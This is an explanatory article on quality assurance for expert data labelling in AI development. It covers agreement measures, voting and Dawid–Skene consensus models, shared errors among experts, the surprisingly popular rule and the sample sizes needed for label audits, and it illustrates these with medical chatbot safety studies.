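# Quality assurance for expert data labelling

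## What expert labelling is and what it means for a label to be good

Expert data labelling means recording judgements about data when those judgements require special training. Each recorded judgement is a label, such as a category, a score, the answer key to an exam question, a yes or no on one line of a grading scheme, or a preference between two answers. The people who give labels are called annotators, and expert annotators are those with the training the task requires. AI developers need expert labels to train and grade models. Quality assurance is how they check whether the labels are right and fix the ones that are wrong.

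A user asks OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o what to do about a constipated child, and it offers tips for "your baby", including water or a little diluted fruit juice. To most people this reads like ordinary family advice. The physician judging the answer objected that infants under six months should not drink water at all, since it can fatally upset the balance of salts in their blood. The example comes from Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, who collected 888 answers to 222 patient questions from four chatbots, nearly all of them in late 2024. They instructed physicians to label an answer unsafe if any element of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

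Nearly any adult can tell in a second whether a photo shows a cat, and anyone who looks at the photo afterwards will see a labelling mistake at once. By contrast, nothing in the text of the constipation answer reveals the error. The annotator has to know the fact about infants and notice that the user never gave the child's age. Someone who doesn't know the fact will not feel unsure and will mark the answer safe. Draelos and colleagues had only one physician judge each question so that they could cover more questions with limited physician time, so a mistake by that physician would have gone straight into the results.

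### Where expert labels go

Many expert labels become answer keys in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started from 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, and specialists rated how far the benefit of each outweighed its harm, with three ratings per action and 12,747 in total. A model's safety score depends on which of those actions it recommends and which it leaves out.

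Open-ended answers can rarely be marked against an answer key, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). In *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, experts also gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. Rubric grading therefore involves two kinds of label, the criterion with its weight and the later decision that a given answer meets it, and either can be wrong. Paying experts to write the criteria seems to improve grading. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a result that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the accuracy of AI graders by about 27%.

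To produce preference data, annotators pick the better of two answers. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, which predicts what annotators would choose, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Annotators without the relevant training tend to prefer well-written answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists choosing a fluent but wrong answer as a common error in preference data, and expert labels as one remedy.

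The last large use of expert labels is checking AI graders. Physicians cannot read every answer that every new model gives, so an AI model often does the grading, and its grades have to be checked against physicians' judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) describes the 60,896 individual physician decisions that HealthBench includes for this purpose. Checking AI graders against each other is not enough. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which different models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, although each was consistent with itself.

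### What wrong labels do

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on training. In the training it studies, a program compares the model's answer with a key and rewards a match. Zhu and Kang took 600 items from BIRD, a dataset that pairs plain-language questions with database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). One author proposed each correction and another verified it. Five models trained on the original items were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

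Zhu and Kang found that training a model on wrong mathematics answers lowered its accuracy by 8–10% compared with training on clean data. Earlier work had suggested that wrong answers hardly matter, because a model trained only on them did nearly as well as one trained on right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked those "wrong" answers and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct. The remaining answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, and it received a much higher average reward on them during training than on the clean key, so it was rewarded for errors it already tended to make. Preference data carry a similar danger. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models memorise mistaken preferences and that training with those reward models amplifies the mistakes.

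Wrong labels also distort measurement. If 6% of an answer key is wrong, a model that is always right scores 94%, and a model that scores 96% must have reproduced some of the key's mistakes. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites estimates of 6.1% wrong labels in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in text, and 23.9% in TACRED, which records relations between people and organisations. Benchmarks that need experts have faults too. Zhu and Kang mention the thin test coverage in SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark.

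Safety figures are especially sensitive to labelling errors because the failures being counted are rare. The safest chatbot in the Draelos study gave unsafe answers 5.0% of the time, or about 11 of 222 answers. If the physicians had overlooked four of these, the reported rate would have been 3.2%.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable to the extent that labelling the same items again gives the same labels, whether the same annotator or a different one does it. They are valid to the extent that they capture what the project set out to record. Klie and colleagues give the usual view that validity requires reliability, but reliability does not guarantee validity. A project can measure reliability by having people label items twice, but it cannot determine validity from the labels alone.

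Suppose three physicians who treat only adults judge the constipation answer. None of them thinks of a four-month-old, so all three mark it safe, and they would do so again next week. Their labels on this item are perfectly reliable but wrong. This is a shared error, a mistake that several annotators make on the same item for the same reason. Comparing the three physicians' labels with each other will not expose it.

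Labels can also be correct for one question but invalid for another. PKU-SafeRLHF is a public preference dataset whose annotators marked the safer of two answers. When *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran the chosen answers through an AI safety filter, the filter classified 82.2% of them as unsafe. The filter surely made some mistakes, but the main cause is clearly that the safer of two harmful answers is still harmful. A developer who reads "chosen" as "safe" is using the labels to answer a question the annotators weren't asked.

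Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, so a project should establish what its responses mean before combining them. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them when one label is common. If nearly every answer is safe, two annotators who mark "safe" without reading will agree nearly always. Chance-corrected measures subtract what guessing would produce. The best known for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

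κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels, and pₑ is the share that would match if each annotator assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. pₑ is calculated by multiplying the two annotators' proportions for each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

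Suppose physicians A and B each mark the same 100 chatbot answers:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two physicians match on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, so pₒ = 0.90. By chance they would both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. This mediocre score is fair, since the physicians agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. If the 90 matches had split evenly into 45 safe and 45 unsafe, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

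The table also shows that agreement is a poor measure of correctness. If each answer is either safe or unsafe, exactly one label is wrong in every disagreement, so the 10 disagreements mean that at least 10 of the 200 labels are wrong, an average error rate of at least 5%. The table gives no useful upper limit on the error rate, because both physicians could be wrong on any of the 90 answers where they agree.

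Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement. It is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and redistributed at random. For the table above it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. People use alpha because it is more flexible. *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, by Inel, Draws and Aroyo, explains that it works with any number of annotators, with categories as well as ordered scales, and with items that some annotators skipped. By the usual convention, a value above 0.8 is strong and one near 0.6 is acceptable, though Inel and colleagues want each case judged by its task. A low value may mean a subjective task, bad guidelines or unqualified annotators, and it isn't possible to determine which from the value alone.

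Both measures give odd results when a label is very rare. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, had people read research papers and note, among other things, whether each reported its annotators' country of origin. The readers agreed on 88.7% of 71 annotation tasks, yet alpha was −0.052. Those figures are consistent with eight disagreements and no tasks where both readers answered yes. Alpha is negative because the readers disagreed on 11.3% of the tasks, slightly more than the 10.7% expected by chance. Kunilovskaya and colleagues treat the negative value as an artefact of too few positive cases, which seems right.

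In medical studies, agreement between evaluators can depend heavily on the question they are asked. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians with ChatGPT on advice about medicines, three evaluators reached an alpha of 0.943 on which answer they preferred but only 0.486 on which answers contained factual errors. The expert evaluator found errors in 12 of the 70 physician-written answers, while the beginner found them in 4. Agreement on safety also varies between studies. Clinicians in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, reached a kappa of 0.44 to 0.50 on safety, lower than on the other qualities they rated. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewers who marked advice on mouth ulcers as safe or unsafe reached an agreement of 0.855, though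 the paper notes that its agreement figures describe consistency and do not establish validity.

### Three controls from crowdsourcing

Most standard methods for managing label quality come from crowdsourcing, where a project splits its work into small tasks and pays many strangers online to do them.

Repeated labelling has several annotators label the same item, then combines their answers into a consensus label by vote or with a statistical model. The idea is that careless mistakes are less likely to agree with each other than correct answers are.

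In a random audit, a reviewer the project trusts rechecks a sample of finished labels to estimate the error rate of the rest. A similar check uses gold items, which already have trusted labels and are secretly mixed into the ordinary work to test labellers.

Labelling software can enforce rules at the moment of entry by rejecting an empty field, a score outside the scale or two labels that contradict each other. Klie and colleagues cite a 2011 paper which concluded that tools can automate part of quality control, but that people still have to inspect the results.

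These controls work well on the tasks they were developed for, and Klie and colleagues cite several studies in which crowdworkers matched experts. But the controls depend on four assumptions that hold for the cat photo and are all doubtful for the constipated child.

- **Many annotators are competent.** A vote helps when most voters know the answer. If one annotator in five knows the rule about infants and water, the vote will usually discard the one correct label, a risk that Inel and colleagues note for majority voting in general.
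- **The right answer is recognisable on sight.** An auditor who does not know the rule will look at the wrong label and approve it. The software will accept it as well, because "safe" is a permitted value.
- **Checking is cheap.** For *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, each expert received $44.1 to $73.5 per item for work on a reference answer and its rubric, and three experts worked on every item in turn. That makes roughly $130 to $220 per item.
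- **One answer exists.** Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found that three psychiatrists agreed poorly on chatbot responses, worst of all on suicide and self-harm, and interviews traced the differences to clinical philosophies that each psychiatrist could defend.

### Who annotates, and who settles disagreements

Research on language technology has nevertheless moved away from using crowd workers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues identified 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the field's main conferences and one of its journals. They used an AI model to extract the details. The model's agreement with a hand-checked set of 72 tasks was 0.606 (alpha), compared with 0.585 between two human readers.

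| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| A named group outside the crowd (students, experts, hired assistants) | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| The paper's own authors | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Annotators with high expertise | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| Training of annotators reported | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| No procedure for resolving disagreement | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Majority vote | 14.1% | 12.0% |
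| Consensus discussion | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Decision by an expert | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The share of tasks with highly expert annotators nearly doubled, while the handling of disagreement barely changed. The first finding is uncertain because human readers matched on the level of expertise only 52.1% of the time, though the fall in crowdsourcing also suggests that expertise rose. The second is uncertain because the row for no procedure includes tasks with a single annotator per item, where no disagreement can arise, and tasks where the researchers simply averaged the scores. That row also reflects only what papers report, and some teams surely settled disagreements without reporting it. Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model's output reported less about their methods than papers that built a dataset, even though their main claims often depend on the annotators' judgements.

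Klie and colleagues had found much the same in an earlier set of 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. The papers that described how they reached a final label mostly used majority vote, and only three datasets reported using a statistical model to weigh the annotators' answers.

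## Repeated labelling and voting

How much repeated labelling helps depends on how often each annotator is right. Suppose an item has two possible labels, three annotators are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. A majority vote is right when all three are right, which has probability p³, or when exactly two are, which can happen in three ways with probability p²(1 − p) each:

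P(vote is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Each annotator is right | Three vote | Five vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 |

With annotators who are right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. When accuracy is only 40%, voting makes the labels worse, and adding voters makes them worse still. The threshold is an accuracy of one half, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a modern version, in which the chance of a wrong vote shrinks exponentially with the number of voters if accuracy is above one half, while a wrong vote becomes increasingly certain if accuracy is below it.

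In expert labelling, each expert can easily be right less than half the time, and a majority vote is then less accurate than a single expert. If only one physician in five knows the rule about infants and water, a majority vote of three physicians labels the constipation answer correctly about 10% of the time, compared with 20% for a single physician.

A vote also gives a specialist and a novice equal weight. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) proved in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* that for labels with two options, voting matches the best possible method in the long run only if all annotators are equally accurate. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the vote is right 82% of the time, so the project would do better to use only the first annotator's labels.

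Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, show the same problem in real data. On 36 medical questions, a vote among 45 crowdworkers was right 66.7% of the time, while the best single worker scored 92%. Their algorithm looks for a group of workers who agree with each other unusually often, on the theory that people who know the answers agree more than people who are guessing. A vote within that group scored 97.2% on the medical questions. But people who share a misconception can also agree with each other, and on a set of English questions the same method scored 40%, below the 46.7% of an ordinary vote.

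### The Dawid–Skene model

Votes can be weighted by each annotator's skill, but that skill is usually unknown because measuring it requires items with trusted labels. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the annotators' skill and the true labels together, using only the annotators' labels. Many later consensus models build on their method.

The model gives each annotator a confusion table. For chatbot answers marked safe or unsafe, the table records how often this annotator flags answers that really are unsafe, and how often they flag answers that are safe. This is more informative than a single accuracy score, since a physician who raises too many alarms and one who misses too many dangers can be equally accurate. The procedure, as McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, describe it, goes back and forth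 between the tables and the labels:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Take the guesses as the truth and fill in each annotator's table by counting. Also count how common each label is overall.
3. Take the tables as the truth and recalculate every item. For each possible true label, multiply its overall frequency by the probability, according to the tables, that each annotator would give the label they gave. Then scale the results so that they add up to one.
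4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and continue until the numbers settle.

Suppose that after a few rounds the estimates are as follows. One answer in ten is unsafe. Physician A flags 90% of unsafe answers, physicians B and C each flag only 40%, and all three each wrongly flag 2% of safe answers. A then flags an answer that B and C pass. The probability that an answer is unsafe and gets these labels is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0324, and the probability that it is safe and gets them is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0173. The probability that this answer is unsafe is therefore 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0173), or about 65%, and the consensus label becomes "unsafe" even though two of the three physicians passed the answer.

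All this depends on having enough labels to fill in the tables. If a physician labels 50 answers and five of them are unsafe, the estimated share of unsafe answers the physician catches is based on only those five, and one mistake changes it by 20 percentage points. With ten categories, each table has 90 numbers to estimate instead of two, and many of them will be based on no items.

Another problem is that expert projects often have only two or three labels per item, which is too few to both fit the model and check its assumptions. With two annotators and two categories, the labels provide three independent facts: the share of items that both flag, the share that only A flags and the share that only B flags. The model has five unknowns (two per annotator, plus the overall frequency of unsafe answers), so many different solutions fit the labels equally well. Three annotators provide seven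 facts for seven unknowns, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns but not to check the model's assumptions.

McCluskey and colleagues tested the Dawid–Skene model on simulated annotators, varying the number of annotators from 3 to 40, categories from 2 to 20 and items from 50 to 2,000. When annotators' accuracy ranged from roughly chance to 80%, the model beat majority vote by a statistically significant margin in 59 of 420 combinations. Only four of those 59 had eight or fewer annotators, and about 80% of them had two or three categories. When every annotator was right more than half the time, the model beat majority vote in 5 of 70 combinations.

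Majority vote never clearly outperformed the model in these simulations, so trying the model had little downside. With only ten runs per combination, the comparison would have missed modest gains. The simulated annotators also spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong categories, which left little pattern for a confusion table to capture. Their mistakes were independent, which is an optimistic assumption for experts with the same training.

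### Shared errors

Experts on a panel may share a blind spot. For example, each might be right with probability 0.95 on 90% of items, but with probability 0.3 on the other 10%, which depend on something their training left out. A single expert would then score 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 88.5%. If mistakes were independent, the voting formula would give 96.3% for three such experts. Because they share a blind spot, the formula has to be applied to the two kinds of item separately. The vote is right on 99.3% of the ordinary items and 21.6% of the hard ones, or 91.5% overall.

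| Panel | Labels right |
|---|---|
| One expert | 88.5% |
| Three experts, by vote | 91.5% |
| Five experts, by vote | 91.5% |
| Seven experts, by vote | 91.2% |
| Unlimited experts, by vote | 90.0% |

An infinitely large panel would get every ordinary item right and every hard item wrong. Going from three experts to five barely improves accuracy, and adding more slowly reduces it, because a larger panel is less likely to be right by luck on the hard items. Aksu proves the general rule that, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of items on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) points out that a vote errs exactly as often as one annotator in the extreme case where all annotators make their mistakes on the same items.

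All three experts are wrong on 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.7³ = 3.4% of items. If their mistakes were independent, that would happen on only 0.15%. These items account for 40% of the vote's errors. Because the experts agree on them, a project that sent every disagreement to a perfect reviewer would not correct any of them.

A common way to express the damage is the effective panel size, the number of independent annotators whose vote share would be as steady as that of the real panel:

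effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of annotators and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two of them. The effective size is n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. However large n becomes, the effective size never exceeds 1/ρ, because the share of annotators who are right varies from item to item partly through individual slips, which average out as the panel grows, and partly through causes that affect everyone, which do not. In the example above ρ is about 0.37, so three experts are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no panel of such experts is equivalent to more than 2.7. Even at ρ = 0.1, as Aksu notes, a thousand members are equivalent to about ten.

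The effective size does not predict accuracy. In the example, it keeps rising towards 2.7 while accuracy falls from 91.5% to 90%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula describes the averaging of standardised errors, and applies directly to raw error rates only if the annotators' errors have equal variance.

A project also cannot estimate ρ from its labels alone, because agreement between experts does not show that they share errors. Two experts who are always right agree on every item but share no errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately for items with different true answers, since pooling them makes accurate annotators look heavily correlated. Both counting shared errors and separating items in this way require knowing the true answers first.

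### How large the effect is in practice

Measuring ρ well requires a trusted answer and many labels for each item, which is expensive with experts, so the clearest measurements come from panels of AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

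All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Some of these may not be real errors, because the majority among people was slim on contentious items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective size of the nine-model panel was only 2.7. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors.

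A result from law is closer to expert labelling. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A project needs an answer key to know which model is best.

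A panel with a low effective size can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product attributes in online shops, used 21 AI judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families. Replacing a near-duplicate with a different kind of annotator therefore helps more than adding another near-duplicate.

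How far this applies to people is uncertain. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, noticeably better than the models. But the comparison favours people because the reference label was the majority view of the same group, so a mistake shared by most of the 100 people counted as the correct answer.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines the errors that models share. Of 198 expert-level science questions, four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six. On two of the six, their answers were right but in a different format from the key. On one of the remaining four, a chemistry question, every model followed the convention of reporting a quantity per mole. On another, about accelerating rotation, all four set up the problem the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, while the key gave 3,536. On a third, they all named the right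 compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure. Human experts could plausibly share all these habits.

Better statistical methods for combining labels help little. Dawid–Skene assumes that annotators make mistakes independently once the true label is given, so it treats three matching wrong labels as evidence that the label is right and that the three annotators are skilled. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that the method's estimated error rates can therefore be too low. On Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, below the plain vote. Across his four datasets, it closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the real panel and one whose members make independent errors.

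### High agreement, low kappa

Raw agreement flatters annotators when one label is common, and for a rare category it can be almost worthless. Suppose two physicians each mark the same 1,000 chatbot answers and each flags 20 as unsafe:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 962 | 18 | 980 |
| **A: unsafe** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Total** | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

They agree on 964 answers, or 96.4%. By chance they would agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08%, so kappa is (0.964 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.08. Of the 38 answers that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only two, so they almost never agree on which answers belong in the category that matters to the project.

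One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common the category is. Suppose two physicians each catch 80% of unsafe answers, wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, and err independently. If half of the answers are unsafe, their kappa is 0.63. With the same skill, their kappa is 0.35 if 2% are unsafe and 0.13 if 0.5% are. A low kappa on a rare category may therefore mean poor annotators or just few positive cases, and comparing kappas between datasets with different proportions of unsafe answers is misleading. Publishing the full agreement table avoids most of this confusion.

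### A labelling project under expert supervision

In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) compared annotators' agreement with their correctness while a labelling project was still running. The annotators searched internet memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling and whataboutism. Two companies supplied the annotators, who had at least a bachelor's degree and trained on written guidelines, a video tutorial and a practice sample. One team labelled 9,000 memes and the other 1,000.

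Two annotators labelled each meme separately, first using only its text and then with the image. They then met a third person, the consolidator, to discuss every label and agree on a final set. Each week an expert in argumentation relabelled 100 of the finished memes, wrote a report on the mistakes and went through them with the team. The expert checked 1,661 memes in all.

Bassi and colleagues sorted the mistakes in the finished labels into three types:

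| Type of error | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The expert found a technique that the team had not recorded | 1,102 |
| Incorrect | The team recorded a technique that the expert judged absent | 706 |
| Substituted | Both marked the same stretch of text but named different techniques | 193 |

More than half of the errors were omissions. Agreement between annotators is particularly bad at exposing omissions, since two people who both overlook a technique agree that it is absent. Omissions were also common in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), where two experts labelled texts separately and then discussed their differences. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from consistent to contradictory, because one expert had overlooked a contradiction that the other had spotted. The discussion could not reveal contradictions that both had overlooked, because their labels did not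 differ.

For the larger team, the study calculated kappa week by week. Single annotators agreed poorly with the expert (0.13 to 0.38). The finished labels agreed better (0.46 to 0.61), so the discussions evidently helped. But annotators' labels were not reliably closer to the expert's in weeks when they agreed more with each other. Bassi and colleagues conclude that agreement does not correlate with correctness. This is a little too strong, because with about 13 weekly figures a correlation must exceed roughly 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. It is safer to conclude that agreement cannot establish correctness, since two annotators and a consolidator had agreed on every one of those 2,001 wrong labels.

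The weekly feedback seems to have worked better on incorrect labels than on missed techniques. Incorrect labels came in bursts, often for one technique at a time, and fell quickly after the expert explained the definition. Missed techniques persisted in both teams. Bassi and colleagues suggest that incorrect labels come from misunderstanding a definition, which teaching can fix, while missed techniques come from overload, lapses of attention and differing readings of a meme. The project had no comparison group without feedback, and a burst of errors tends to subside by itself, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The reference labels came from one expert, whose work the research team reviewed only informally.

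Expert checking was the costly part, so the study also includes a model for deciding when the expert should check next, given the current error rate. In the model, a flexible schedule costs 4,716 units, compared with 5,469 for the fixed weekly one. Bassi and colleagues warn against taking this comparison literally.

### The surprisingly popular rule

All the methods so far assume that the most common answer is a good starting point. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can find the right answer when most people are wrong. Everyone answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

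Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the large city they have heard of. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get this wrong. Suppose 60% of people say yes. If Philadelphia were the capital, even more would, perhaps 90%. People who are unsure which of these situations they are in will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. The actual figure of 60% is lower than predicted, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

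Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. In the test closest to expert labelling, 25 dermatologists judged photographs of 80 skin lesions as benign or malignant, and biopsies supplied the true answers. The rule agreed with the truth better than majority vote did, as measured by kappa, in this test and all the others.

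A typical labelling project would struggle to use the rule because its proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents. Suppose a chatbot answer is safe, 85% of all physicians would say so, and on average physicians predict that 80% will. With thousands of physicians, the rule correctly picks "safe" because 85% is higher than the predicted 80%. With three, a single dissenter lowers the share who say "safe" to 67%, below the prediction, and the rule picks "unsafe". At least one of the three will dissent in 39% of such cases, so the rule will be wrong that often, while a majority vote will be wrong in 6%.

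The rule also works only if someone on the panel knows the answer. If three physicians all overlook the danger of water for infants, 100% of them vote "safe". No predicted share can exceed 100%, so the rule selects the wrong answer. It cannot overturn a unanimous vote, even though that is when a small panel most needs help.

Later tests found only modest gains, even with larger groups. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) applied the rule to forecasts of football games, elections and basketball games. Among people who had scored well on a football quiz, it got 130 of 216 games right, compared with 127.5 for majority vote (a tied vote counts as half). In the full group of football forecasters, it did worse than the vote. For the elections, it got 91 of 110 races right among people who did well on a politics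 quiz, compared with 87.5 for the vote, but only 79 among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable, compared with 85 for the vote. Only six of the football forecasters rated themselves that highly, which Rutchick and colleagues judged too few for reliable group predictions, but six would be a large panel in most expert labelling.

### When to vote

Voting is appropriate when annotators are about equally good, each is more likely right than wrong on every kind of item in the set, and most mistakes come from haste or fatigue. Plenty of expert work meets these conditions. For example, any attentive physician will usually judge correctly whether a chatbot's answer tells the user to call an ambulance, and a majority vote among three physicians will remove most of the slips. Dawid–Skene is worth trying when there are many annotators of uneven ability, hundreds of items and few categories.

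Where annotators are likely to share a blind spot, adding a fourth with the same background helps little. Someone with a different background, such as a paediatrician on a panel of physicians who treat adults, can help a lot, but only if the others cannot outvote them. One solution is to recheck every item on which the annotators disagree. The review behind SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the software benchmark, took a similar approach. Three engineers examined each task, and the most serious objection counted even if only one of them raised it. In the earlier example of three experts with a blind spot, a vote leaves 8.5% of labels wrong. Rechecking every disagreement would cover 19% of the items and, if the recheck is always right, would leave 3.4% of labels wrong.

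## Random audits, gold items and tools that enforce rules

Rechecking every disagreement leaves out items that all the annotators agree on, even when they are all wrong. A random audit can include these items because every finished label is equally likely to be selected.

### How many labels to check

Even an auditor who never makes a mistake may draw a lucky or unlucky sample. If a share p of the labels is wrong and the auditor checks n of them, the share the auditor judges wrong falls within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p in 95% of audits. To measure an error rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points, the auditor therefore needs

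n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456 checks.

At the rate LexRubric paid each of its legal experts, 456 checks would cost about $20,000 to $33,500. Smaller audits are much less precise. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) considers a batch of 1,000 labels of which 5% are wrong. Checking 100 of them gives a margin of 4 percentage points either way, so the auditor can say only that between 1% and 9% of the labels are wrong. Checking 200 reduces the margin to 2.75 points.

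Finding no errors in a small sample is only weak evidence that the error rate is low. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n checks with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 30 such checks the error rate could still be nearly 10%, and lowering the bound to 1% takes 300.

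These formulas assume that errors are independent, but errors in expert work often cluster. HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, and a physician who misreads a conversation may get several criteria wrong. Suppose an auditor checks all ten criteria in each of 50 conversations, and errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for effective panel size, the 500 checks are worth only about 179 independent ones. The auditor would learn more by checking one criterion in each of 500 conversations, though reading that many conversations takes longer.

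An audit also removes hardly any errors. If 800 of 10,000 labels are wrong and an auditor checks and corrects a random 5% of them, the auditor will find about 40 errors and leave 760, so the error rate falls from 8% to 7.6%.

*OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 1,300 science Olympiad problems, separates correcting errors from measuring them. Every problem gets at least one independent check, and auditors review a random 5% sample each week to track the error rate. That sample is about 65 problems, so even if auditors found no errors in a week, the upper bound on the error rate would be 4.6%. The project also uses the auditors' findings to update its guidelines and retrain annotators, which is the main way a small sample can improve the labels outside it.

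### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A project that receives labels in batches may only need to know whether each batch is good enough. Acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery, answers that question directly. The auditor checks n labels and accepts the batch if no more than c of them are wrong. Suppose the auditor checks 60 labels from a large batch and accepts at most one error:

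| Labels wrong in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 1% |

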